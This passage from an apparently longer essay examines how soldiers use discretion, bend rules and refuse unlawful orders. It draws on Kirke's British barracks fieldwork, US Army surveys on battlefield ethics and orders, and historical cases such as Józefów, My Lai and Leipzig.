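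The bargain is clearest when a superior breaks it, and *Orders is Orders… Aren't They?* opens with three examples. During a winter exercise, equipment worth a couple of thousand pounds vanished from an over-strict sergeant's truck, and he searched for three days until the snow melted. Another unpopular sergeant got stuck in his sleeping bag and called for help, but nobody moved. In a cavalry regiment, soldiers resented a major who constantly enforced "proper high standards", so they added oats to his horse's feed. The horse became almost unmanageable, and the regiment considered it a disgrace for an officer to be unable to control his horse.

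None of these soldiers disobeyed an identifiable order. They had practical discretion because an officer could hardly prove who had overfed a horse, or that a private had heard a call for help. This method works only for people who can wait for their superior to understand the hint.

### Four structures and an overworked company

Kirke thought that bargaining between the weak and the strong explained only part of how soldiers behaved. He found that the same soldiers acted so differently in different settings that no single set of rules could describe their conduct, so he proposed four, which he called social structures. Each is a body of shared ideas and conventions about how people should behave towards one another.

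The formal command structure, the one outsiders know, consists of rank, discipline, and the passing of orders down and reports up. The informal structure consists of the unwritten conventions that apply when formal ones do not, including who may be friends with whom and how frankly a sergeant major may talk to his major. The loyalty and identity structure consists of nested groups. An infantryman sides with his platoon against other platoons, but with all the platoons in his company against other companies. The functional structure covers the work itself and the idea of being "soldierly", and within it a man gains credit for doing the job well, whatever his rank.

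Soldiers move quickly between these structures. Kirke once walked past some of his men who were smoking on a break. The senior soldier called them to attention and saluted. Kirke returned the salute and told him to carry on, and the men went back to their cigarettes. They had gone from the informal structure to the formal one and back in less than five seconds.

A longer incident involves all four. An infantry battalion was on a two-year tour in Northern Ireland, in reserve. Commanders in that position usually gave soldiers as much time off as possible, since nobody knew when the men would have to work as hard as they could. A newly arrived company commander instead put his company through one exercise after another and removed platoon commanders who fell short. The men were exhausted and began to perform badly. "There was no social life happening at all," the battalion's regimental sergeant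 major recalled.

The formal command structure gave the company commander the right to set this programme. His company sergeant major advised him to ease off but could not overrule him when he refused. The functional structure gave the sergeant major a professional reason to persist, because tired soldiers were doing poor work. The loyalty and identity structure gave him another reason, because he shared responsibility for the company's reputation in the battalion.

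He therefore used the informal structure. He raised the matter with the regimental sergeant major, the most senior soldier below officer rank, first in the sergeants' mess and then in his office. The regimental sergeant major waited until the next day before going to the commanding officer, so that the company commander would not be summoned straight after his own sergeant major had called. The commanding officer also waited before having a private word with the company commander. Soon afterwards the training eased.

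Nobody disobeyed or confronted anyone in public, and it took the commanding officer's formal authority to change the programme. The sergeant major had a way to reach that authority without appearing to go over his superior's head. This took several days and several conversations, so the same route is not available to a Patriot crew with 200 seconds to identify an aircraft.

The incident also shows that the model is hard to disprove, because its four structures (official business, unofficial business, work and loyalty) cover almost anything a soldier might do. Kirke tried to address this weakness by making predictions, but he could confirm only a few of the larger ones because he could not revisit the units where he had made them. The four structures are more useful as a checklist for an observer than as a theory of why soldiers act as they do.

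### Rules that superiors let soldiers break

Goffman called unofficial behaviour of this sort "secondary adjustment". Through it, people get round the institution's demands or keep some distance from the roles it assigns them, whereas "primary adjustment" is doing what the institution asks. Some secondary adjustments are disruptive, because people intend them to stop the institution running smoothly. Most are contained, which means that they make life easier without changing the system.

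Kirke saw a contained adjustment in his own storeroom when he was a young signals officer. His sergeant, whom he calls Parish, kept a box of "buckshees", spare radio parts that were not recorded in any ledger. The commanding officer ordered an inspection at which every store had to declare its surpluses. The evening before, Kirke saw Parish carrying the box to a Land Rover and could have stopped him, but did not. When Kirke asked his sergeant major whether he had done the right thing, the sergeant major laughed and explained that the inspecting quartermaster had once run a store himself and knew that every buckshee in the regiment was being moved that night.

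The storekeepers traded these parts with one another to replace lost equipment without paperwork. The quartermaster tolerated the trade up to a point. When a trailer burned, Parish claimed for far more equipment than it had held, and his superiors signed the claim. The quartermaster sent it back with a note saying that he had tried to fit the items into one trailer and could not.

In *Orders is Orders… Aren't They?* Kirke adds his own distinction to Goffman's. He calls a contained adjustment legitimate when the soldiers' immediate superiors treat it as acceptable, and illegitimate when they do not. The buckshees were legitimate, but the oats in the horse's feed were not. An adjustment can remain legitimate for the soldiers but become illegitimate for the superior who allows it, once his own superior objects. A captain who hated steel helmets let his isolated observation party wear berets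 on exercise, against a standing order. After his battery commander caught them, the captain told the men to go back to berets and keep a better lookout.

This is not quite practical discretion, because the quartermaster could have checked but preferred not to. It is not delegated discretion either, because no rule or order granted it and a superior could withdraw it without notice. In one unit in the 1970s, badly paid soldiers routinely exaggerated the mileage on their travel claims, and the pay staff let plausible ones through. After the military police investigated, a few soldiers lost their careers over the same kind of claims that many others had made.

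This kind of tolerance depends on a superior who can choose not to look. If scanners logged every aerial in the store, the quartermaster would have to act on a surplus or explain why he had not, even if he would rather leave Parish his discretion.

### Requirements nobody can meet

American officers face a version of Parish's problem in their paperwork. The overload of required training that Leonard Wong reported in 2002 persisted ten years later, when the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the mandatory tasks in the cycle that prepared units for deployment. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) examined how officers responded. They spoke with scores of officers, from captains on courses to former brigade commanders, and with some civilians.

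An officer who could not meet every requirement had two honest options, to say so or to get a requirement lifted, and neither was usually realistic. Units could seldom report that they had left a pre-deployment checklist unfinished. So officers decided which requirements to meet properly and reported the others as met. Wong and Gerras, in *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, mention other small falsehoods, such as adjusting a trusted sergeant's weight on an evaluation or writing off a shipping container of surplus sunglasses.

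Choosing what to leave out can take good judgment. A captain might rightly drop a lecture on computer passwords to protect time on the rifle range, which is the kind of choice Lipsky's theory predicts. He keeps this discretion by reporting the lecture as done, so his headquarters never learns that the programme is impossible to complete. It goes on adding to the programme, and he has to hide his choices again the next year.

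Wong and Gerras also concluded that many officers had become "ethically numb" after repeatedly signing for things they had not done. These officers had come to see a signature as a way of getting through the bureaucracy. Among other remedies, Wong and Gerras suggested that leaders aim for full compliance but accept an honest report of 85 per cent in some areas.

Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample, so their work shows that many officers are familiar with the practice but not how often it happens. Both are retired Army officers who taught at the Army War College, which may have made people more candid with them, or more eager to complain about headquarters. They concede that the practice may be as old as the Army and common to most large bureaucracies. If so, military training did not create it, but did not prevent it either, even though integrity is one of the Army's seven values.

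### From bending rules to moral judgment

*Orders is Orders… Aren't They?* describes nine main cases of soldiers bending rules, which give little support to the idea that such soldiers have also kept the judgment to refuse a wicked order. In four, soldiers took revenge on a superior. Two kept a storeroom well supplied, one brought in extra money, and one spared people a heavy helmet. In the last, Kirke and a fellow student on a signals course wanted to avoid finishing late on a Friday, so they knotted the broken ends of a telephone cable instead of taking the time to join them properly, which ruined that length of cable. Nobody in the nine cases refused to harm an outsider, but none of the cases gave anyone occasion to.

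Kirke served in Northern Ireland with an ambitious young officer who liked to linger with his patrol in a passage the soldiers called Sniper's Alley, where the accepted practice was to get through fast. The soldiers believed he was risking their lives to impress his superiors, and Kirke agreed. They followed him into the alley anyway, at least partly because he could have punished them for refusing. His order was reckless but probably lawful, so they had no duty to refuse it. Still, they had a strong personal reason to resist, and all they did was write a rude verse about him on the washroom wall.

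However, people who spend every day distinguishing what an order says from what their superior really wants practise a skill they would need to refuse an order. Many of the revenge cases also rest on a shared idea of justice. A lance corporal whom Kirke calls Paulson got drunk at a company party and punched a young officer who had repeatedly humiliated him. When the commanding officer asked why Paulson had done it, the company commander answered, "Because he got there before I did". Paulson lost his rank but avoided a court martial, and had his stripe back within six months. The young officer soon left the battalion.

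However, that justice covered only members of the unit. Soldiers who feel strong obligations to each other may feel none to a prisoner, and loyalty can keep a witness quiet. Kirke raises the possibility that some cases of bullying and prisoner abuse are also secondary adjustments, which soldiers commit after reading, or misreading, their superiors' signals about what is acceptable. Parish used his ability to read such signals when he judged that he could safely hide a box of radio parts, and another sergeant might use the same ability to judge that nobody will mind if prisoners are abused.

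The fieldwork is therefore good evidence against the idea that training leaves soldiers unable to make their own choices. It fits the redirection hypothesis better, since soldiers clearly learned to use their judgment on new questions, such as which orders a superior would let them ignore. It provides almost no evidence about decisions to kill, partly because of where the observers worked. Kirke based his model on regular combat units in barracks between 1974 and 1998, when nearly all their members were men, and left out reservists and special forces.

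He was also an officer throughout. In thirty years in the army he had learned to notice a glance between a sergeant and a sergeant major that a visitor would have missed. But soldiers had good reasons not to tell an officer things, and he acknowledges that he lacked an outsider's detachment. He described some incidents from memory and chose those by intuition. He also changed names and details to protect people, so nobody else can check what happened.

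There are few other studies of this kind. Kirke could name only about half a dozen comparable studies of British soldiers since Hockey's, and the surveys cover American volunteers and German men of one generation. Unofficial life in the ranks can be much harsher elsewhere. In the Soviet army and later the Russian one, longer-serving conscripts beat and robbed newer ones under a system known as dedovshchina, which left many recruits with less freedom than the written rules allowed.

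## What soldiers report about orders, firing and ethics

Sociologists who lived alongside soldiers in barracks learned little about killing. Researchers have mostly had to find out what soldiers do in battle by asking them afterwards, and the answers depend heavily on who asks and how.

### Marshall's ratio of fire

The best-known claim about soldiers not firing came from S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist who became an army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he asserted that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in battle. He often gave a lower figure, which American Heritage reports as 15 to 20 per cent. If he was right, most riflemen were using practical discretion by not firing, and their officers had failed to notice.

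Marshall said he had learned this from group interviews. He gathered the survivors of an action, asked what each man had seen and done, and fitted the answers together until "every fact of the fight was procurable" (quoted by the History News Network). He could question men on Makin Island in the Pacific the day after a Japanese night attack in November 1943, but he did not reach the troops who had landed in Normandy until several weeks after the invasion.

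Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, examined Marshall's records and reported in 1988 that they did not support the figure. The surviving notebooks held no tallies that could be used to calculate a ratio. A captain who had accompanied Marshall in Europe could not remember him ever asking who had fired.

Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, added the recollections of Frank Brennan, who escorted Marshall to two or three of these interviews in Korea in 1953. Marshall sat in a bunker with about half a dozen tired men for an hour or two and made brief notes on a steno pad. Firing came up only incidentally. Brennan thought the method worked well for reconstructing a fight. When he asked Marshall whether the percentages were supportable, Marshall assured him they were, but Brennan was not sure Marshall had ever clearly explained how he arrived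 at them. Chambers concluded that the figure was probably a guess. Brennan was remembering a different war, half a century later, so his account is better evidence about Marshall's habits than about what happened in 1944.

The claim still influenced training. Marshall's book helped persuade the US Army to look for ways to get more men to fire, and after interviewing troops in Korea in 1950 and 1951 he announced that more than half now did. Later writers, notably the former army officer Dave Grossman in *On Killing* (1995), credited realistic training with raising the rate further, to 90 per cent or more in Vietnam. Grossman argued that shooting at man-shaped targets that pop up and fall over conditions soldiers to fire without deliberating. If he was right, this would strongly support the executor hypothesis.

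The Army probably changed its training partly because of Marshall. Nobody can tell how much the changes raised firing rates, because Marshall's starting figure is unreliable and he used the same method to produce his figure for Korea. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, examined Canadian evidence from the Second World War and considered it premature to extend Marshall's findings to other armies.

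Even an accurate count of the men who did not fire would be hard to interpret, because only some of them chose not to. A rifleman may not fire because he cannot bring himself to kill, but also because he is terrified, cannot see anyone to shoot at or has a broken weapon. Brennan's own carbine jammed the first time he tried to use it.

### Reporting a comrade in Iraq

The US Army collected much better data in 2006, when it sent its fourth Mental Health Advisory Team to Iraq. The team's survey, MHAT IV, was the first in the series to ask about battlefield ethics. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took part. They anonymously rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I would report a unit member for the mistreatment of a non-combatant."

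Fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines surveyed said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, published when the Pentagon released the results in 2007. For injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines said they would. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) later gave a lower figure for the same 1,320 soldiers, 44 per cent, without explaining the difference. On either figure, a large share of soldiers did not commit to reporting a killing, though some of them were undecided, since the middle of the scale did not count as agreement.

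The soldiers' willingness to report a comrade varied surprisingly little with the offence. Warner and colleagues found that 44 per cent would report one for injuring or killing an innocent person, 38 per cent for stealing from one and 37 per cent for not following General Orders, which in Iraq included a ban on alcohol. Soldiers who weighed each case separately would presumably have been much more likely to report a killing than drinking. The small differences suggest that many were expressing a general view about informing on a friend. This fits Kirke's observation that justice among British soldiers was mainly for members of the unit.

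In the same survey, 13 per cent of soldiers said they had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant. Eleven per cent said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and 6 per cent said that members ignored them. Soldiers had reason to under-report this conduct, so the true figures are more likely to be higher than lower. The answers also provide evidence, which the barracks studies could not, that soldiers exercise discretion over force in practice.

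A second survey in 2007, of 2,195 soldiers, produced similar results. The general commanding an American division in Iraq then ordered ethics training for everyone under him.

### Ethics training during a deployment

The training lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed short clips from war films, including *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, and used a script to discuss what soldiers should do in such situations. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, so most soldiers heard the message from someone whose orders they followed every day.

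Warner and colleagues assessed the training in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, who received it between December 2007 and January 2008, about halfway through a 15-month tour. They compared 397 soldiers who had answered the 2007 survey with 421 who completed a new one about three months after the training. They drew both samples at random from selected companies, and 84 per cent of those they approached for the second survey agreed to take part.

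| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Had met ethical situations without knowing how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Had insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
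| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |

Chance could explain the fall in hitting and kicking, because so few soldiers admitted to it, but not the other changes in the table. The training's effect is harder to establish, because the whole division received it and the study had no untrained brigade for comparison. If, hypothetically, a similar untrained brigade elsewhere in Iraq had gone from 36 to 50 per cent on the first question over the same months, 14 of the 23 points gained in the study would have had nothing to do with the film clips.

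Warner and colleagues reply that time alone should have made matters worse. Across Iraq in 2007, soldiers who had been there longer behaved worse and were less willing to report a comrade, and heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. This is a good answer to the suggestion that soldiers mature during a tour, but it does not account for events particular to those months. Violence in Iraq fell sharply between the two surveys, and a quieter winter would have given soldiers fewer occasions to damage property or kick a bystander. The second group had seen more combat in total, but the combat question covered the whole deployment, while the misconduct questions covered only the last three months.

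The answers about reporting are also less reliable because soldiers had been taught what to say. During the training, leaders presented the earlier survey results and discussed soldiers' reluctance to report violations. Three months later, the soldiers answered the same questions. Some had probably changed their minds, and others had learned which answer their leaders wanted. Anonymity reduces the fear of punishment, but it does not stop people from giving the answer they were taught.

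Even so, the results count against the view that command only produces obedience. In this case the chain of command told soldiers to judge one another's conduct, and that changed at least what they regarded as the right answer.

### The duty to disobey

Surveys about refusing orders are rarer. In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 Americans on active duty and asked them to describe in their own words what would make an order unlawful. Nine per cent said they would "obey any order", another 9 per cent did not know and 2 per cent had no comment (Carpenter and Santoso, *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law*, 2025).

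The headline figure comes from the remaining 80 per cent. UMass Amherst (2025) described them as understanding a moral and legal duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law, even against orders. That is a generous reading of short written answers. About 25 per cent of all respondents wrote of a duty to disobey orders that were "obviously wrong", "obviously criminal" or "obviously unconstitutional", and 8 per cent mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40 per cent gave examples. Harming civilians was by far the most common, at 26 per cent, and others included torturing prisoners and harming American troops. More respondents appealed to international law than to American law.

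Fewer were prepared to disobey when the survey named a particular order. Carpenter and Santoso found that between a third and a half would refuse orders to torture prisoners, to shoot civilians or deprive them of food, or to carry out a nuclear attack on a city. So some people who recognised the duty in general would still carry out an order that many lawyers would call clearly criminal.

The answers also changed with the order of the questions. Of the troops who were asked the nuclear question first, 69 per cent said they would obey, compared with 56 per cent of those who had first answered questions about unlawful orders. If each group contained about half the sample, a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. In a separate test, telling troops that shooting civilians violated international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 points.

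The same laboratory put a similar nuclear question to 750 veterans and serving personnel that month. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority*, only 44 per cent said they would comply, 42 per cent would refuse and 14 per cent chose "other". Some of the last group said it would depend on whether the United States had suffered a nuclear attack first. They may have thought that an order to retaliate would be lawful. Including veterans and offering a third answer probably both lowered the compliance figure.

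### The dispute over reminding troops

Five months later, on 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress released a video reminding troops of this duty. The lawmakers, who had all served in the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, told them, "You can refuse illegal orders." The government had recently sent the National Guard into several cities and attacked boats in the Caribbean that it accused of smuggling drugs, but the lawmakers did not specify which orders they had in mind, according to Good Morning America. President Donald Trump called their message "seditious behavior, punishable by death".

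In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, formally censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and began proceedings to decide whether to cut his rank and pension. Kelly sued. Forty-one former military leaders told the court that he had merely restated "a settled principle of military law", according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*. On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment while the case continued. Hegseth replied that "sedition is sedition", according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment for call to resist* (2026). The government appealed, and the appeal court scheduled arguments for 7 May.

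The lawmakers were right that the law obliges soldiers to refuse clearly criminal orders. The strongest objection to the video is that a reminder during a controversial operation, without naming an order, may lead soldiers to doubt lawful orders too. The video's defenders can reply that soldiers need the reminder most when an operation's legality is in doubt. Both arguments assume that reminders affect soldiers, and the 13-point difference in the Massachusetts survey gives that assumption some support.

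In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (March 2026), Oberfield tested the effect of reminders more directly in an experiment, asking American service members how they would respond to a president who gave anti-democratic orders. Some remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made respondents more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but a similar message from military leaders had no effect.

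The second result is surprising if soldiers simply follow their commanders, and it contrasts with the apparent success of leader-led training in Iraq. The two cases are not closely comparable, however, because a sergeant who spends an hour discussing prisoners with his own squad may have more influence than a statement from distant generals, and the treatment of civilians is a less partisan subject than the conduct of a president. The experiment also does not show that the video worked, because the experiment's message came from both parties, whereas only Democrats appeared in the video and the president immediately denounced them. The public was also divided over the video. In a poll reported in Truthout's *More Approve of Dems' Message to Military Members Than Trump's Sedition Attacks*, 46 per cent were in favour of the message and 39 per cent were against it.

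### From answers to refusals

Carpenter, who directs the Massachusetts laboratory, says in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* that whether its respondents would actually disobey is "a murkier question" than whether they recognise the duty to do so. Soldiers who refuse an order risk a court martial, a superior's anger and the contempt of friends who may have to do the job instead, while survey respondents risk nothing by ticking "refuse". If a few survey questions can move the answers by 13 points, pressures of that kind could change conduct much more. They might occasionally encourage refusal, for instance when somebody else in the unit has already refused.

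Questionnaires also tend to examine one principle at a time. In *Mixed Messages*, Joyce (2021) used a survey experiment to study conflicts between principles. She worked with the Armed Forces of Liberia, which American trainers had helped build from scratch and had taught to respect both human rights and civilian control. She predicted that soldiers who had to choose between the two would fall back on loyalty to the group. She found preliminary evidence that the conflict weakened their support for human rights. A soldier may sincerely endorse every principle taught in an ethics course without having a settled view about which should take priority.

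Some of the Massachusetts respondents imagined avoiding an open confrontation by asking questions, creating diversions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". These resemble the quiet methods Kirke saw in British regiments, and they make refusals harder to count. A soldier who reports sick may be recorded as a patient, and somebody else may carry out the order.

Surveys are much better evidence of what soldiers know and what they think their colleagues expect than of how they act. Few of the American troops polled in 2025 believed they must obey every order, and many could name a crime they should refuse to commit. This counts against a version of the executor hypothesis in which training removes the idea of refusing. The surveys from Iraq also show that soldiers may know a rule and still feel little obligation to enforce it against a friend.

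This knowledge would help the Patriot lieutenant less than it would help an infantryman, because she can rarely see what would make an order unlawful. To measure how she would use her discretion, a survey would have to ask what evidence she would want before trusting a "hostile" label on her screen, and how long she would wait for it.

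## Recorded cases of refusal and what made them possible

Few of the Americans who told pollsters they would refuse to shoot civilians are likely to have received such an order. Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, was ordered to shoot civilians in occupied Poland in July 1942, and its commander let some of his men decline. West German investigators questioned 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s, so historians know unusually well who declined.

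### The offer at Józefów

Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, used the investigators' files to reconstruct the first massacre by a battalion of reservists, mostly dockers, drivers and clerks from Hamburg, with an average age of 39. On 12 July Major Wilhelm Trapp told his officers that the next day the battalion would round up the 1,800 Jews of the village of Józefów, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. A reserve lieutenant, whom Browning later called Buchmann, told Trapp's adjutant that he could not take part and asked for other work. He got the job of escorting the labourers.

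The other ranks learned of the task at daybreak, after a night drive, standing in a half-circle around Trapp. In tears, he explained the orders and said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. After some moments, one man did. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve more men then stepped forward. In all, less than 3 percent of the men took up the offer.

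Others got out of the shooting later. When several men asked the captain of the first company for a different assignment, he refused, but his sergeant gave guard duty to several who asked him instead. A few hung around the trucks and tried to look busy. Some shot one or two people and then asked to stop, or missed on purpose until an officer excused them. When a sergeant in the second company repeated Trapp's offer, nobody accepted. Most of the men went on shooting until the end. Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in 2024), estimated that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers.

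These policemen had permission to decline, at least from their major. They also had the information they needed, since each man in the first company's firing squads walked into the forest beside the person he was about to shoot. Time explains some of the difference between Buchmann and the rest. He heard about the shooting the day before and could speak to the adjutant privately. The others had a few moments to decide, in front of men they would live with for months. But the shooting lasted all day, and most of those who could have asked to leave did not. Permission, information and time may be necessary for a real choice, but they were not enough to make most of these men refuse.

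Browning thinks conformity was the main reason most men did not refuse. The battalion had to carry out the killing no matter who stepped out, so a man who refused left his share to his comrades and implied that they were doing wrong. Most refusers avoided the implied criticism by saying they were too weak to shoot. One man who stayed said he had not wanted his comrades to think he was a coward. Buchmann and a self-employed craftsman, who both refused, said they had businesses at home and did not need a career in the police.

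These men faced fairly mild consequences for refusing. One got extra guard duty and no promotion, and his officers considered him "no man". Buchmann returned to Hamburg that November and later won promotion. Browning adds that in 45 years of postwar trials, no defendant documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to the dire punishment that so many claimed to have feared. Still, the battalion's refusers depended heavily on Trapp. When he was absent and the local Security Police gave the orders, even Buchmann led his men to a shooting.

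### Reluctant or willing

Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist who worked from the same files, thought the men killed because they believed it was right. He and Browning debated this at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which published their speeches in *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). Goldhagen thought most Germans already saw Jews as a deadly danger that their country had to eliminate. He quoted a member of the battalion who recalled so many volunteers for the firing squads that some had to stay behind. He also found at least nine police battalions in which the men knew they did not have to kill.

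Goldhagen objected that Browning's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent had no evidence behind it. He excluded any testimony in which a former policeman excused himself, unless someone else confirmed it. His suspicion was reasonable, because a man under investigation for murder had a motive to say he had missed. Browning answered with a witness who had no such motive. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. He recalled that three of its thirteen policemen consistently stayed away from operations against Jews, and that nobody seemed to bother them. That is 23 per cent, but the sample is very small and comes from a different unit.

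Browning also described a reprisal in January 1943, when men from Battalion 101 shot twelve to fifteen elderly Poles in the village of Niezdów. They carried on after hearing that the German policeman they were avenging had only been wounded. Antisemitism cannot explain that killing, although contempt for Poles might.

Browning and Goldhagen agreed that the men could have refused, but disagreed about why so few did. If Goldhagen was right, few refused because few wanted to, and Józefów is weak evidence about pressure from comrades or commanders. If Browning was right, men carried out an order that disgusted them even though they were free to decline it. Frydel writes in *Ordinary Men?* that later historians have mostly looked for a position between the two. On either view, the policemen had more discretion than they used. Long military training can hardly explain why, because most of them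 were middle-aged conscripts who had never seen combat.

### A helicopter crew at My Lai

On the morning of 16 March 1968, an American infantry company entered My Lai 4, a hamlet in South Vietnam. An Army inquiry led by Lieutenant General William Peers later found that Captain Ernest Medina had given his men the impression that only the enemy would be there, according to the summary reproduced in Famous Trials' *The Son My Village Incident*. The soldiers met no resistance and killed at least 175 to 200 people, nearly all of them women, children and old men. Army criminal investigators, working from a census, put the number of residents killed at 347.

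Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a small scout helicopter overhead with a crew of two. "Everywhere we'd look, we'd see bodies," he recalled in ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969*. From the air, the crew could see several large groups of dead at once, while a soldier among the houses might see only what his own squad was doing.

Thompson took some time to understand what he was seeing. According to the inquiry's chronology, also on Famous Trials, he marked wounded villagers with smoke at around nine o'clock so that the infantry would treat them. He could radio only one gunship, whose crew passed his messages to a second crew, who passed them to headquarters. By 9.45 his request for medical help had become a report of eight or nine bodies with military equipment to collect. Medina went to look and shot a woman there.

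Thompson landed three times. He first landed between about 9.15 and 9.30, beside a ditch full of dead and wounded people, and asked a sergeant about helping them. The sergeant said the only way to help them was to kill them, and Thompson thought he was joking. After takeoff, the crew chief saw a sergeant firing into the ditch.

Later the crew noticed children in a bunker and American soldiers approaching it, so Thompson landed again. His door gunner, Lawrence Colburn, testified that Thompson told the crew to shoot back at the Americans if they fired on the villagers. A lieutenant said the only way to get the people out was with a hand grenade. Thompson told him to keep his men where they were, and coaxed out between twelve and sixteen people. Another pilot landed his gunship and flew them to safety in two or three trips. On the third landing, Thompson's crew went down into the ditch, found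 a slightly wounded boy and took him to hospital.

Thompson did this without authorisation, but no one had ordered him to kill anyone. He belonged to an aviation unit and did not answer to the officers on the ground. He had a crew who backed him, another pilot willing to land, and the means to take people away. He had enough time to come back after misjudging the first encounter, although most of the people in the ditch were dead by then.

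### Refusals on the ground

The infantrymen had fewer of these advantages. Lieutenant William Calley, who commanded one of the platoons, was standing at the ditch and firing into it himself. According to *Summation of Aubrey Daniels for the Prosecution*, when another soldier, Paul Meadlo, asked James Dursi why he was not shooting, Dursi answered "I can't" and "I won't". Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, testified at Calley's trial that he had refused when the lieutenant asked him to use his gun. He also remembered that Meadlo was crying as he fired.

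Dursi and Maples could see what Meadlo could see, so information does not explain why they refused and he obeyed. Like most of the refusers at Józefów, they did not prevent the killing, because other men with rifles were standing next to them and could do the shooting. When a soldier in another platoon protested that he could not shoot the people his squad had rounded up, his squad leader told him to hand them over to Captain Medina, according to Time.

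Obedience also ended some of the killing. At around 9.20, one platoon received an order to stop and promptly obeyed. The others went on for about another hour.

Thompson complained to his company commander before noon, and other aircrew confirmed what he said. His account became milder as it went up the chain of command, and the colonel who was supposed to investigate it reported that it was unfounded. Many men in the two infantry companies involved had committed no crime, yet the Peers inquiry found that none of them reported what the others had done. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Thompson's fellow officers shunned him as a turncoat in the years that followed. He and his crew did not receive the Soldier's Medal until 1998.

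### When whole units refuse

Individual refusals seldom stop an operation if someone else can do the work. The German authorities in Poland seem to have understood this. Browning noted in his debate with Goldhagen that a member of a killing unit could abstain from shooting, but a member who encouraged others not to shoot faced a court martial.

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model helps to explain why the first few refusals matter so much. Suppose each of 100 soldiers will refuse once a certain number of others have. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first refusal triggers the second, and eventually all 100 refuse. But if the second soldier needs two others instead of one, the first refuses alone and everyone else obeys, even though only one soldier's threshold has changed. At Józefów,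 ten or twelve men followed the first to refuse, perhaps because Trapp had silenced the captain, and then the chain stopped.

Political scientists have studied such chains by comparing how armies respond to mass protest. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). About 53 per cent of the mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Non-violent campaigns were much more likely to win when members of the security forces changed sides or stopped obeying, which happened more often when campaigns were large. Causation probably runs both ways, since soldiers have less to fear from disobeying a government that already seems about to fall.

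Sharon Erickson Nepstad's *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011) compares three successful uprisings with three failed ones and concludes that troop loyalty was the most important difference between them. In a later article on the 2011 Arab uprisings, Nepstad found that soldiers were more likely to stay loyal when they benefited from the regime and expected it to survive. Ethnic and religious divisions also mattered. In Bahrain, a Sunni monarchy used largely Sunni forces, many recruited abroad, against mostly Shia protesters, and those forces fired on them.

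One of the best-known cases of restraint occurred in the East German city of Leipzig on 9 October 1989, when at least 70,000 people marched through the centre against the communist government. The government had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and militia, though some militia members had refused to turn out. The conductor Kurt Masur, two other local figures and three party officials had issued an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast in the streets. Mary Elise Sarotte describes in *The Collapse* (2014) how Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the local party, telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions, and Krenz promised to call back. The crowd was much larger than expected, and Hackenberg decided to let it pass when it had almost reached his men. Krenz called to approve the decision only after the marchers had gone by.

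Nobody in Leipzig had to disobey an order to shoot. Hackenberg had no order to attack and no permission to stand down, and he had to decide within minutes. The men deployed in the streets could see that the marchers were peaceful and might include their own neighbours. Their officers could not be sure how many of their men would fire, and that uncertainty may have restrained the authorities as much as any refusal.

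A senior officer's refusal does not always lead others to refuse. In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the student protesters. The Chinese authorities replaced him, sent the army in under other commanders and imprisoned him for five years.

### Refusals nobody recorded

Historians know about Dursi because the Army put Calley on trial, and about Buchmann because prosecutors in Hamburg spent years interviewing policemen. Most refusals have left no such records. If an officer quietly talks a superior out of a massacre, there is no massacre to investigate. Members of Battalion 101 claimed that, when nobody was watching, they had let people escape during ghetto clearings. Some no doubt did, but a guilty man could invent the same story, and usually nobody survived to confirm or deny it.

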